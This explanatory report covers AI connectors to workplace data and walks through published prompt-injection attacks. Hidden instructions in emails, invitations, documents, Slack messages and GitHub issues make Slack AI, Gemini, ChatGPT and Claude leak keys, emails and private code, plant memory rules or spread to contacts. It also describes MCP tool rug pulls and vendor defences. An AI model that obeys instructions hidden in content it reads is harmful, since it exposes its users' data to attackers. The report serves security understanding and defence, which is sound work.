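| Connection | Marta's likely answer | Priya's likely answer |
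|---|---:|---:|
| Each person's own account | 27% | 20% |
| Team account that can open both files | 27% | 27% |
| Team account that can open only the price list | 20% | 20% |

If they use their own accounts, Priya gets the wrong figure for Leeds but learns nothing that the company meant to keep from her. The broader team account gives her the right figure, from a file she is not allowed to open. The narrower account protects that file, but Marta, who could have found the 27% herself, may quote the showroom the wrong price unless she checks the source.

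The same problem applies to editing. If the team account can edit the price list and Priya can only view it, she could ask ChatGPT to make a change that Google would not let her make herself. An approval prompt would not necessarily help, since Priya might be the person approving the change.

In Slack, the answer reaches still more people. Marta can let @ChatGPT use her own connected drive for a request. Priya can't use that connection, but she can read the reply if Marta asks in the sales channel. The reply might show Priya a figure she was not supposed to know, with a link to the negotiation file that she can't open.

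An administrator may not be able to solve this by enabling @ChatGPT only in a channel for managers. OpenAI warns that channel restrictions in Slack do not apply to direct messages, so Priya may still be able to message the assistant privately. The assistant does not respond to Slack guests or work in channels shared with other companies, which reduces the risk from outsiders, but a guest in an internal channel could presumably still read its replies to an employee.

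It is safest to give the team account access only to what every team member may open. Bhatt and colleagues proposed a similar rule, that everyone who receives an answer should have permission to see its sources. Marta would then use her own connection, in a private chat, for anything in Negotiations. Someone also has to review the account's access whenever a new person joins the team, because a trainee, for example, may not be allowed to open everything the five managers can.

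### The end of synced copies

OpenAI withdrew synced connectors in two stages. On 10 August 2026 it stopped employees from setting up their own synced connections. On 14 August it disabled existing connections and began deleting the synced data. Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub had live replacements. OpenAI was working on replacements with the makers of six other applications, including the customer-record systems Pipedrive and Zoho CRM, and it told administrators to warn users that they would lose access in the meantime.

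In August OpenAI advised companies that still needed synced Google Drive or SharePoint content to use the administrator-managed version. It retired that version too on 16 October, so companies that had followed the advice had to change their setup again. The synced Microsoft Teams connector had lasted only five months. OpenAI did not explain the decision in its release notes, though live connectors spare it from keeping copied files and permissions up to date.

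Companies lost both the faster search and a useful way of setting up access. OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app with admin-managed sync in ChatGPT* describes how an administrator connected Teams once for the whole workspace, while each member still got answers only from messages they had permission to read. A team connection also saves employees from connecting their own accounts, but it gives every employee the permissions of the connected account. With a live app, members generally have to connect their own accounts to keep their individual permissions.

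When OpenAI retired the synced connectors, it added controls over live content, available in Enterprise workspaces where OpenAI has enabled them. In Google Drive, an administrator can block a whole shared drive but not a single folder or file. If Negotiations is a folder on the sales drive, Marta's firm must rely on Google's permissions or move the folder to another drive. In Microsoft Teams, administrators can block particular teams, but this doesn't cover ordinary one-to-one and group chats. In Outlook, they can exclude emails with chosen sensitivity labels, but the control doesn't check the labels inside attached files, so a confidential contract attached to an unlabelled email could get through.

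### Connectors, apps and plugins

OpenAI changed the name of these connections twice in under a year, and the second change brought back a word from 2023.

| Period | Name | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | Plugin | An outside service that ChatGPT could call |
| Until December 2025 | Connector | A link for searching another application, and later for acting in it |
| From 18 December 2025 | App | The former connectors, as well as interactive services such as Canva |
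| From July 2026 | Plugin | A package that can contain apps, skills and templates for setting up apps |

The term "app" stayed in use after "plugin" returned. A plugin for preparing sales meetings, for example, might contain instructions and the Google Drive app. If an administrator disables the app, the plugin can stay installed and its instructions may still work, but it cannot open the drive. Installing the plugin does not give anyone access to the app. Administrators now find most of these settings under Plugins, which includes a link called "Manage Legacy Apps".

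The return of plugins coincided with the retirement of custom GPTs, which had replaced the original plugins in 2024. In April 2026 *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) called the agents "an evolution of GPTs", and OpenAI's security overview that month said the company was exploring ways to convert GPTs into agents. By September OpenAI had chosen plugins instead, and its migration tools now convert GPTs into plugins. Once a company migrates a GPT, the original becomes read-only. Companies that rebuilt their GPTs as agents in the spring can keep using those agents.

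## Hidden instructions in shared content: attacks on Slack AI, Gemini and ChatGPT

Connectors bring other people's text into the prompt, and some of those people may be hostile. Between August 2024 and January 2026, security researchers published at least six demonstrations in which a message, email, calendar invitation or document made Slack AI, Google's Gemini or ChatGPT misuse its access to a user's data. As with EchoLeak, permission checks did not help, because the users were entitled to see the data.

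### Slack AI: a message in a channel with one member

Slack AI answers questions using a company's Slack messages. It searches the user's private channels and every public channel, including those the user has never joined. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed how one employee could use this to steal data from another.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a test in which a user had saved an API key, a string that works like a password for software, in a private Slack note. An attacker in the same workspace created a public channel, invited nobody, and posted a message there containing a prompt injection. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, its search found both the note and the attacker's message. Slack AI then put the key in the address of a link, and the attacker's server received it when the user clicked.

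The attacker needed access to the company's Slack, and the victim had to ask about the key and then click the link. But the victim had little reason to be suspicious, because the answer cited only the private note. In a second test, which produced a phishing link, Slack AI cited the attacker's message. Because of this inconsistency, users could not rely on the citations as a warning.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that letting any member search public channels was "intended behavior". The attacker's message was in a public channel, but the key came from a private one. PromptArmor then published its findings, and Slack announced a patch the next day, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

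Slack AI also began to read uploaded files and connected drives on the day of the report. PromptArmor thought an attacker might no longer need access to Slack if an employee uploaded an outsider's document with hidden instructions in it. It had not tested this, but a year later another firm demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT.

### Gemini: fourteen attacks by email, invitation and shared document

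Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They put hostile instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The attack began when the user asked a routine question about their messages, meetings or files.

The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios in five classes. "Short-term context poisoning" affected the current conversation, and "permanent memory poisoning" left instructions in the assistant's long-term memory. "Tool misuse" used a tool against its user. In the other two classes, the hostile text triggered another of Gemini's agents or opened another app on the user's phone.

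The results included spam, phishing, disinformation and deleted calendar events. Gemini also exposed emails and meeting details, revealed the user's location through the web browser, and streamed video of the user through Zoom. The researchers used Google's smart-home controls to open the windows and turn on the boiler in a flat. A hidden instruction that starts a video call could matter more to workplaces, since few offices connect their heating to a chatbot.

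To rate the risks, the researchers adapted a standard for cybersecurity in cars. They scored the impact of each threat on the user's finances, daily activities, safety and privacy, and used the highest of the four. They then scored how practical the attack was on six factors, from 0 to 3, and took the average. Here is how the theft of a user's emails through a calendar invitation might score (the numbers are an illustration, not the researchers' own):

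| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 3 | The attacker needs little technical knowledge |
| Opportunity | 3 | The attacker can send an invitation at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the user's email address |
| Preparation | 3 | It takes less than a day |
| User interaction | 2 | The user has to ask a common question |

The average is 2.67, which counts as "very likely" because it is at least 2.4. Email theft also has a "critical" impact, so the overall risk is critical.

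Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. (No whole number out of 14 gives 73%, so they must have counted the threats differently from the scenarios.) The rating measures how easy an attack would be more than how often anyone tries it. Averaging the scores can also hide a serious obstacle to an attack. If the theft in the table required secret knowledge of how Google built the assistant, the knowledge score would fall to 0, but the average would still be 2.33, or "likely", and the risk would still be "very high".

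The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect prompt injection. Google said it had tested these defences internally and deployed them to all users before the findings became public. The researchers then rescored the threats and found that the risk could fall to between very low and medium.

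Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its live products. The researchers used only their own accounts, so nobody else lost any data.

### AgentFlayer: what counts as "zero-click"

In August 2025, the security firm Zenity presented AgentFlayer, an attack on ChatGPT's connectors. A user uploads a document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary, but invisible text in the document makes ChatGPT search the user's connected Google Drive for API keys instead. The user's browser then sends out the keys in an automatic request for an image, as in EchoLeak.

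Zenity called this a "0click" attack because the user doesn't have to do anything more after uploading the file. But uploading a stranger's file is itself an action, and a company can warn its staff about it. Radware, another security firm, later demonstrated an attack that also began with the user giving ChatGPT a hostile file, and eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* called that attack "one-click".

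The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* described a more dangerous version, in which an attacker only had to share the document with the victim. ChatGPT might then find it in the victim's Drive while answering a harmless request, such as one to summarise a meeting. Marta could avoid the first version by not uploading strangers' files, but she could do much less about the second, because outsiders can share files with her without asking.

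The second version is plausible, since a connector searches whatever is in the drive, but Zenity demonstrates only the upload in its written account, so "zero-click" is too strong on that evidence. Even in the press version, the user has to ask ChatGPT something. The label is most useful if it means that the user doesn't have to open, upload or click anything the attacker supplied.

The attack could extract only small amounts of data and, as The Decoder noted, could not transfer whole documents. A small leak can still be serious, because an API key is short and may give access to a whole database.

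ChatGPT already checked image addresses before loading them, but Zenity got past the check. OpenAI quickly patched the specific route that Zenity had demonstrated.

### ShadowLeak: data that leaves from OpenAI's servers

ShadowLeak, an attack that Radware disclosed in September 2025, used ChatGPT's deep research mode with a Gmail connection. The attacker sent an email with instructions hidden in its formatting. The victim had to ask ChatGPT for a research report on their recent emails, but did not have to open the attacker's email. While preparing the report, ChatGPT read that email, found an employee's name and address in another message, and used its own browsing tool to send them to the attacker's server.

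Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports that the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of an email with the same wording as one that Radware published, but reports that it worked 50% of the time. Radware had several versions of the email, and OpenAI may have tested a less reliable one or a different state of the product. The difference matters little to a company, because an attacker who succeeds half the time can send a second email.

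Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

### What an employer's monitoring can see

In AgentFlayer, the data left through the user's browser. If Marta is on a company laptop, her employer may have software that records or blocks the sites her browser contacts. That software could stop the request to the attacker's server, or at least log it for someone to investigate. But it would have to recognise the request as suspicious, which is hard because the request looks much like any other image loading in a browser.

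In ShadowLeak, the request went straight from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. It did not pass through Marta's laptop or the company's network, so the employer's own tools could not record it. Marta would not see a broken image or a strange link either. To investigate such a leak, an employer depends on the provider's records. OpenAI offers eligible Enterprise and Edu customers logs of app activity, which could show that ChatGPT had read a mailbox. This is weaker evidence of a leak than a record of the data leaving, because Marta had asked ChatGPT to read her mailbox.

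Radware suggested that companies remove hidden text from emails before a chatbot reads them, but thought monitoring whether the chatbot's actions still match the user's request would be more effective. On the same page, Radware promoted its own product for protecting AI agents. Monitoring is a reasonable suggestion, but customers can monitor only the actions that the provider reveals.

### GeminiJack: a routine search in Gemini Enterprise

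In December 2025, Noma Labs disclosed GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's Google mail, calendars and documents. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. When an employee later ran a related search, such as one for the company's budgets, Gemini found the instructions and followed them, searching the connected data for whatever the attacker wanted. The employee's browser then sent the results to the attacker by loading an image whose address contained them.

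GeminiJack fits the zero-click label better than AgentFlayer, because the employee only had to run an ordinary search. The employer could in principle have seen the data leave, but Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* quotes Noma as saying that the attack triggered no traditional security tools.

GeminiJack could also extract more data than AgentFlayer. Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, said in TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* that the team had extracted "lengthy emails" and had not tested the maximum.

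Noma reported the flaw to Google in June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, though TechNadu gives the date as 6 May. Google had resolved it by November. Noma wrote in its blog post that the fix addressed the core problem of Gemini confusing instructions with content. But according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Levi said Google had not disclosed how the fix worked. Because models still cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content, it is safer to assume that Google blocked only this particular attack route.

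### ZombieAgent: instructions that stay in memory

In September 2025, the month it made ShadowLeak public, Radware told OpenAI about another set of flaws in ChatGPT, which it called ZombieAgent. The basic attack again began with an email, and the user had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. The data again left from OpenAI's servers, but one character at a time, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*.

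Two other variants went further than ShadowLeak. In one, the hostile text planted rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and ChatGPT followed them each time the person used it. If Marta's chatbot read such an email on Monday, it could still be collecting information for the attacker on Friday, when she asked about something else. Deleting the email would not remove the rules. In the other, the attack could spread by email to the victim's contacts, who would be more likely to trust a message from someone they knew.

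OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. As part of the fix, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT from opening links from emails. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* advises companies to turn off memory if their staff don't need it. That seems sensible for a team that handles payroll, though people who use ChatGPT for long projects would miss memory.

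### Demonstrations and real losses

None of the published accounts of these six attacks names a victim. The researchers stole data from test accounts or their own, and the products' makers fixed the flaws. Two sources seem to suggest otherwise, but with little evidence.

The first is Radware's announcement of ZombieAgent, in which one of the company's vice presidents says that firms cannot see what AI agents do in the cloud and that attackers "are already exploiting" this blind spot. The legal notice at the end of the announcement (Radware, 2026) gives that sentence as an example of a forward-looking statement, a category that covers the company's beliefs and expectations. The announcement describes no actual theft.

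The second is a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that "incidents of data theft had already occurred", but the summary is labelled "AI generated". The database's entry on AgentFlayer, OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents*, says that someone could have used the demonstration maliciously, and treats this as a sign of realised harm. A count of losses based on such entries will therefore include laboratory tests.

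The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring. If an attack sent a company's data out from OpenAI's servers, the company would have had no record of its own, and the attacker would have had no reason to disclose the theft.

### Whether the attacks are changing

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), including Nassi from the Gemini study, argue that prompt injection has grown into something closer to malware, which they call "promptware". They divide an attack into seven stages: getting hostile text into the prompt, overcoming the model's refusals, finding out what it can access, staying in memory, receiving further instructions from the attacker, spreading, and doing the intended damage.

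The paper reviews 36 cases from about three years. According to its summary, at least 21 of them passed through four or more stages. The introduction gives the figure as at least fifteen, which is hard to reconcile with the summary. The paper also reports that attacks went from three stages in the early cases to five in recent ones.

The six demonstrations fit this trend. The Slack AI attack ended when the user clicked the link, while ZombieAgent could stay in memory and spread. But the survey's researchers chose cases they considered "prominent", including academic studies as well as real incidents. A simple attack that made headlines in 2023 would hardly be worth publishing in 2026, so researchers have a reason to add stages. The sample therefore shows that more elaborate attacks have become possible, but is weak evidence that criminals are using them.

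The products changed over the same period, which probably explains much of the trend. An attack can persist in memory only if the chatbot has one, and it can spread by email only if the chatbot can send messages. Each new feature of this kind may also add a stage to the attacks.

OpenAI says a plain command on a web page was once enough for an attack to work, but the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. It calls these attacks "real-world", though its one detailed example came from security researchers.

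### OpenAI's check on web addresses

OpenAI wanted a stronger protection against these leaks than the simplest one, which would be to let ChatGPT contact only well-known sites. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a trusted site may forward a request to another site, and that a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index of public web addresses, compiled by software that has no access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically. An address newly made up to carry Marta's 27% discount for the Leeds showroom would not be there, so ChatGPT would have to try another site or show her a warning.

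The check can also interrupt users over honest links, because many of those carry personal details too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car-search link that reveals the user lives in London. The link is useful, but ChatGPT may have to ask before opening it. Some site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and links to those sites always require confirmation. Marta could get used to approving such links, which is the problem OpenAI saw with strict lists.

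The check covers data sent out in a web address. OpenAI does not claim that the check guarantees a page is trustworthy or free of hostile instructions.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for a small group of people, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it. OpenAI extended it to personal and self-serve Business accounts from June.

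Lockdown Mode turns features off with fixed rules and does not rely on a model to recognise an attack. The table follows OpenAI's current guide, *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images in ordinary answers | May not appear |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in canvas | Cannot use the network |
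| Files from the web for data analysis | ChatGPT cannot download them, but users can still upload files |
| Apps on personal and self-serve Business accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in workspaces managed by an administrator | Whatever the administrator allows |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | Unchanged |

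Users with a personal or self-serve Business account can turn on Lockdown Mode themselves and turn it off for a single chat. In a managed workspace, the administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it.

Lockdown Mode would probably have blocked both of the earlier ChatGPT attacks, because AgentFlayer needed an image to load and ShadowLeak needed deep research and live browsing. It is less clear whether the mode would stop ZombieAgent. It would cut off live browsing but would not affect memory, so a planted rule could remain. If an administrator had also left an email app able to send messages, the chatbot could still send data out.

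Apps are therefore the main gap for companies. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable untrusted apps for people in Lockdown Mode, and to avoid write actions if an attacker might see the result. Drafting a private note is safer than posting in a channel that outsiders can read. The guide also says that administrators can reduce outbound requests by indexing content in advance, but few companies are likely to have that option now that OpenAI has retired its synced connectors.

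The mode would also make ChatGPT much less useful to Marta. On a self-serve Business account, she could lose live search of the sales drive and the ability to draft an email from it. Willison quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, as saying the mode was "not meant for everyone" but was an excellent tool for people at higher risk because of who they are, their work or their data. A payroll clerk may fit that description as much as an executive does.

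OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label alongside Lockdown Mode for some features that use the network. It acknowledged that the industry's defences do not yet fully address these features' risks, and said it would remove the label from a feature once the defences did.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an article about its web browser, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult, but it was optimistic about reducing the risk.

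OpenAI's main method is to find attacks before outsiders do. It trained a model to write prompt injections, test them on a simulated copy of the Atlas browser's agent and improve them. In one attack the model found, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a hostile email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and released the improved version to all Atlas users.

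The Decoder objected to the comparison with scams, and the comparison does have a weakness. A person who receives a suspicious email can phone the supposed sender, and knows that a stranger's email is not an order from the boss, whereas a model receives strangers' text and the instructions it should follow in the same stream. The comparison also suggests that users must learn to live with the problem, although OpenAI decides what its chatbot can access.

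By March 2026, OpenAI was focusing more on limiting the damage from attacks. It wrote that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compared a chatbot to a customer-service worker whose employer caps the refunds they can issue because some customers will deceive them. A rule that limits Marta's chatbot to approved email domains would work the same way.

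The table describes the six demonstrations. The amounts are what the researchers reported taking, and a real attacker might have taken more.

| Attack | Where the text entered | What it could reach | What the user had to do | How data left | Amount taken | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, August 2024 | Message in a public channel | The user's private channels | Ask a related question and click a link | Browser, through the link | An API key | Patch announced in August 2024 |
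| Gemini, August 2025 | Email, invitation or shared document | Mail, calendar, home devices and phone apps | Ask about messages, meetings or files | Browser on the user's device | Emails and meeting details | Defences deployed before publication |
| AgentFlayer, August 2025 | Uploaded document; a shared one in press accounts | Google Drive and other connected apps | Upload the file and ask for a summary | Browser, through an image | API keys, but not whole documents | Specific route patched in 2025 |
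| ShadowLeak, September 2025 | Email | Gmail; probably other connected apps | Start deep research on emails | OpenAI's servers | An employee's name and address | Early August 2025 |
| GeminiJack, December 2025 | Email, invitation or shared document | Company mail, calendars and documents | Run a related search | Browser, through an image | Long emails; maximum not tested | By November 2025 |
| ZombieAgent, January 2026 | Email or shared file | Mail, files and other connected apps | Ask for help with Gmail, or share the file | OpenAI's servers | One character at a time | 16 December 2025 |

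## Claude's connectors and the Model Context Protocol

In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rather than try to build every connector for Claude itself. MCP is an open standard that lets other companies connect their applications to any chatbot that supports it. OpenAI later adopted it for ChatGPT's custom connectors. The standard avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it makes a company's data depend on servers that many different developers write, run and can change.

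### Why a shared standard saves work

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) describes the problem that every new data source needed its own custom integration. Suppose five chatbots all need to work with 40 applications. Without a standard, developers have to build an integration for every pair, or 5 × 40 = 200 integrations. With a standard, each chatbot's maker adds support once and each application's maker builds one server, which is 5 + 40 = 45 pieces of work. In general, M chatbots and N applications need M × N separate integrations, or about M + N pieces of work with a shared standard. Adding a sixth chatbot would take 40 more integrations without the standard, but only one more piece of work with it.

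The protocol reduces programming work, but each company still has to decide which of the 200 pairings to allow, and one faulty server can now affect users of any of the five chatbots.

Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP within five months. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and Microsoft added it to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, the same month. Google followed in April. By July 2026 the main MCP software kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026). Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure is a poor measure of how many people use MCP.

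### One request, from sign-in to result

MCP divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user sees, such as Claude. It creates a separate client for each server, and the client handles all communication with that server. The server offers a connected application's tools and carries out calls to them.

Suppose Northway Freight, the invented haulage firm, has replaced its old ChatGPT plugin with an MCP server, and Marta asks Claude where her oak tables are. If she hasn't connected Northway before, Claude's client first queries the server to find which sign-in service it uses. Marta then signs in through OAuth, as with other connectors, and the client receives her token.

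The client then asks Northway's server for its list of tools. The list can depend on Marta's permissions, so a colleague who may only track deliveries might not see the tool for rebooking them. Once the model has chosen a tool, the client sends a message like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "track_delivery",
    "arguments": { "order_number": "NF-2041" }
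  }
}
```

The first line gives the version of the message format, and the `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. A real message would also include the protocol version and details about the client. Northway's server checks Marta's token, looks up the order and returns a result with the same `id`, perhaps "Out for delivery, due Thursday". If the order number is wrong, the server can return an error that the model reads before trying again.

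Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends that the host show users the inputs before sending them, so that users can spot data that should not be sent. Because these are recommendations, a host that never asks for approval can still comply with the standard.

The specification is stricter about annotations, the labels a server can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. It requires clients to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a dishonest developer could mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files.

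### From a desktop app to Claude Cowork

Claude Enterprise had a link to GitHub in 2024, before MCP existed. At first, the Claude Desktop app could use only local MCP servers, which ran on the user's machine. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Local servers suited developers, but few companies would want to install and update a server on every employee's laptop.

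On 1 May 2025 Anthropic launched Integrations, which let Claude use remote servers. Anthropic's *Claude can now connect to your world* lists ten services at launch, including Asana, PayPal, Zapier and the project software Jira. Integrations began in beta on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans and reached Pro subscribers on 3 June. Claude's research mode could already search Google Workspace, and Integrations let it search the connected services too.

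A connector for Microsoft 365 followed in October 2025. According to Briefly's *Anthropic connects Claude to Microsoft Teams, Outlook, and OneDrive*, it used MCP and let Claude search SharePoint and OneDrive files, Outlook email and Teams chats. Team and Enterprise administrators had to enable it before employees could connect their accounts.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, launched in January 2026. The following month it gained connections to Google Workspace, Docusign and WordPress (Bonifield, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork is plugging AI into more boring enterprise stuff*). A user could ask it to fill in a contract from a folder on their laptop and prepare it for signature in Docusign. Cowork became generally available on macOS and Windows on 9 April, with usage monitoring and role-based access controls (Releasebot, 2026, *Claude Apps Release Notes*).

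When Cowork runs on Marta's laptop, local servers use the laptop's network connection, but remote connectors do not. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* says that Claude contacts remote servers from Anthropic's cloud, whichever Claude app the person is using. Her employer's network monitoring would therefore miss this traffic, as it would have missed the data that ShadowLeak sent from OpenAI's servers.

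### What an organisation can control

On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner (Anthropic's term for a top administrator) has to add a connector before employees can use it. Each employee then normally signs in with their own account, so Claude has delegated permission. The current settings differ slightly between the two plans.

| Setting | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add a connector | Owners | Owners, and people whose role lets them manage shared libraries |
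| Employees can request connectors | On by default | Off by default |
| File transfers through connectors | Off by default | Off by default |
| Memory in Cowork | Off by default | Off by default |
| Different connector permissions for different roles | No | Yes, since May 2026 |

For each tool, an owner can choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and employees cannot override the choice. At Marta's firm, the owner could let Claude search email but block it from sending any. If an Enterprise role has a different setting for the same tool, Anthropic applies the stricter of the two.

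Research mode is an exception to the usual approval process because it can call connector tools without asking again. Anthropic advises users to start it only after disabling any tools that can change data. Employees could easily forget this step, so it is safer for an owner to block write actions that nobody needs.

Custom connectors can also use a shared connection through a single API key, which carries the same risk as ChatGPT's team accounts.

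In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a way to authorise a connector once for a whole organisation, starting with customers of the sign-in provider Okta. According to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, employees get access based on their existing groups and roles. This makes it easier to give new employees the right connectors. But employees no longer approve access themselves, so an administrator's mistake could affect a whole department before anyone questions it.

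### Asana: one customer's data shown to another

Asana, which makes software for planning projects and tasks, released its MCP server on 1 May 2025, the day Claude's Integrations launched. The server had a bug that could expose one customer's data to another. The security firm UpGuard thought the bug had probably been there from the start.

Asana discovered the fault on 4 June, took the server offline and corrected the code. It notified customers on 16 June. Lyons reported in The Register that the server was offline until 17 June and that Asana did not explain the coding error in its incident report.

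The exposed data could include tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). Asana estimated that the fault affected about 1,000 customers. Only information that an MCP user had permission to open was at risk. If Marta had connected Asana, another company might have received details of her sales projects, but her use of the server would not have exposed a project that only the directors could open.

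TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* described the bug as "leaking data for a month". Asana's notice said more cautiously that the bug "could have potentially exposed" information to other MCP users. The public evidence supports Asana's wording because it shows that data could have leaked for about five weeks, but not how often it did.

The fault was in Asana's server and could expose data without an attacker or a prompt injection. A model could request Marta's tasks and get another firm's data back. An approval prompt would not have helped, because the request itself was reasonable. Changing chatbots would not have helped either, since ChatGPT and Copilot could use the same server.

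Asana's quick shutdown prevented further exposure, but customers waited 12 days to hear about the incident. A company that had put a confidential product launch in Asana could have used that time to find out which employees had connected the server and what those employees could open.

### GitHub: a working server and a stranger's instructions

In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated a different kind of failure, using GitHub's MCP server. Developers store each GitHub project in a repository, which can be public or private. In most public repositories, anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report.

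The researchers created a public repository for a simple Pacman game, along with private repositories, and posted an issue containing a prompt injection in the public one. The user asked Claude 4 Opus to deal with the public repository's open issues. After reading the hostile issue, Claude put information from the private repositories in a pull request, a proposed change to the public project. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* noted that the change did not have to be accepted for the information to leak, because anyone could read the pull request.

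GitHub's server had worked correctly. The user was allowed to read the private repositories and to propose changes to the public one, so each request passed its permission check. The model caused the failure by following a stranger's instructions and combining the two kinds of access.

This one connector met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. Invariant Labs calls such a sequence a "toxic agent flow". Unlike EchoLeak, the attack did not need the attacker's own server or a hidden image request. A network filter that allowed GitHub would have let the data through, because the pull request was an ordinary use of GitHub.

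The researchers said developers could avoid the attack by checking each action, but suspected that many would choose "always allow". Their suspicion seems reasonable, since few testers in Anthropic's later study refused a clearly dangerous command. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported the vulnerability as an architectural problem with no obvious fix.

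In August 2025 GitHub began checking MCP calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys. GitHub (2025) presented this as a defence against prompt injection, but the check probably would not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, since a list of private projects contains no passwords. Giving the agent a token that works only for the public repository would be more effective, though a developer whose task involved both kinds of repository would have to switch between tokens.

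When a company investigates a leak, it needs to know which of these failures caused it. After a fault like Asana's, the company needs the server's operator to fix the code and say whose data went where. After an attack like the one on GitHub, the company would have to find the text that misled the model and limit what the agent can access, because updating the server would not be enough.

### When a tool changes after approval

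Asana and GitHub both ran their servers honestly. MCP also carries the risk that a developer changes a tool after a company has approved it, which security researchers call a "rug pull".

Suppose Marta's firm sets Northway's `track_delivery` tool to "Always allow" at a time when the tool needs only an order number. Six months later, someone steals a Northway developer's password and changes the tool's description so that Claude also supplies the customer's phone number and the order's value. The tool's name is the same, and Marta still gets her delivery date. The thief could also leave the description alone and change what Northway's server does with the data it already receives. Claude could not detect that change, because the code runs on Northway's computers.

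As of April 2026, the security vendor PolicyLayer (2026) had found working demonstrations of rug pulls but no confirmed attack on a live MCP system with named victims. Companies do not always notice or disclose such attacks, but PolicyLayer had a commercial reason to report any it found.

The July 2026 revision makes some changes to a server's tools easier to notice. A server's tool list now includes how long it stays current (five minutes in the specification's example), so the client can fetch a new one when it expires. Servers should also return tools in a consistent order, which makes two lists easier to compare. A server that supports change notices should send one when its tools change, but a malicious server could fail to do so. None of these rules requires the host to ask the user for approval again.

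Anthropic's directory of connectors offers another check. It listed more than 950 servers by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A "Verified" connector has passed a review for quality and security, though Anthropic warns that verification "isn't a security audit". A "Community" connector has passed only automated checks, and Anthropic does not review custom connectors.

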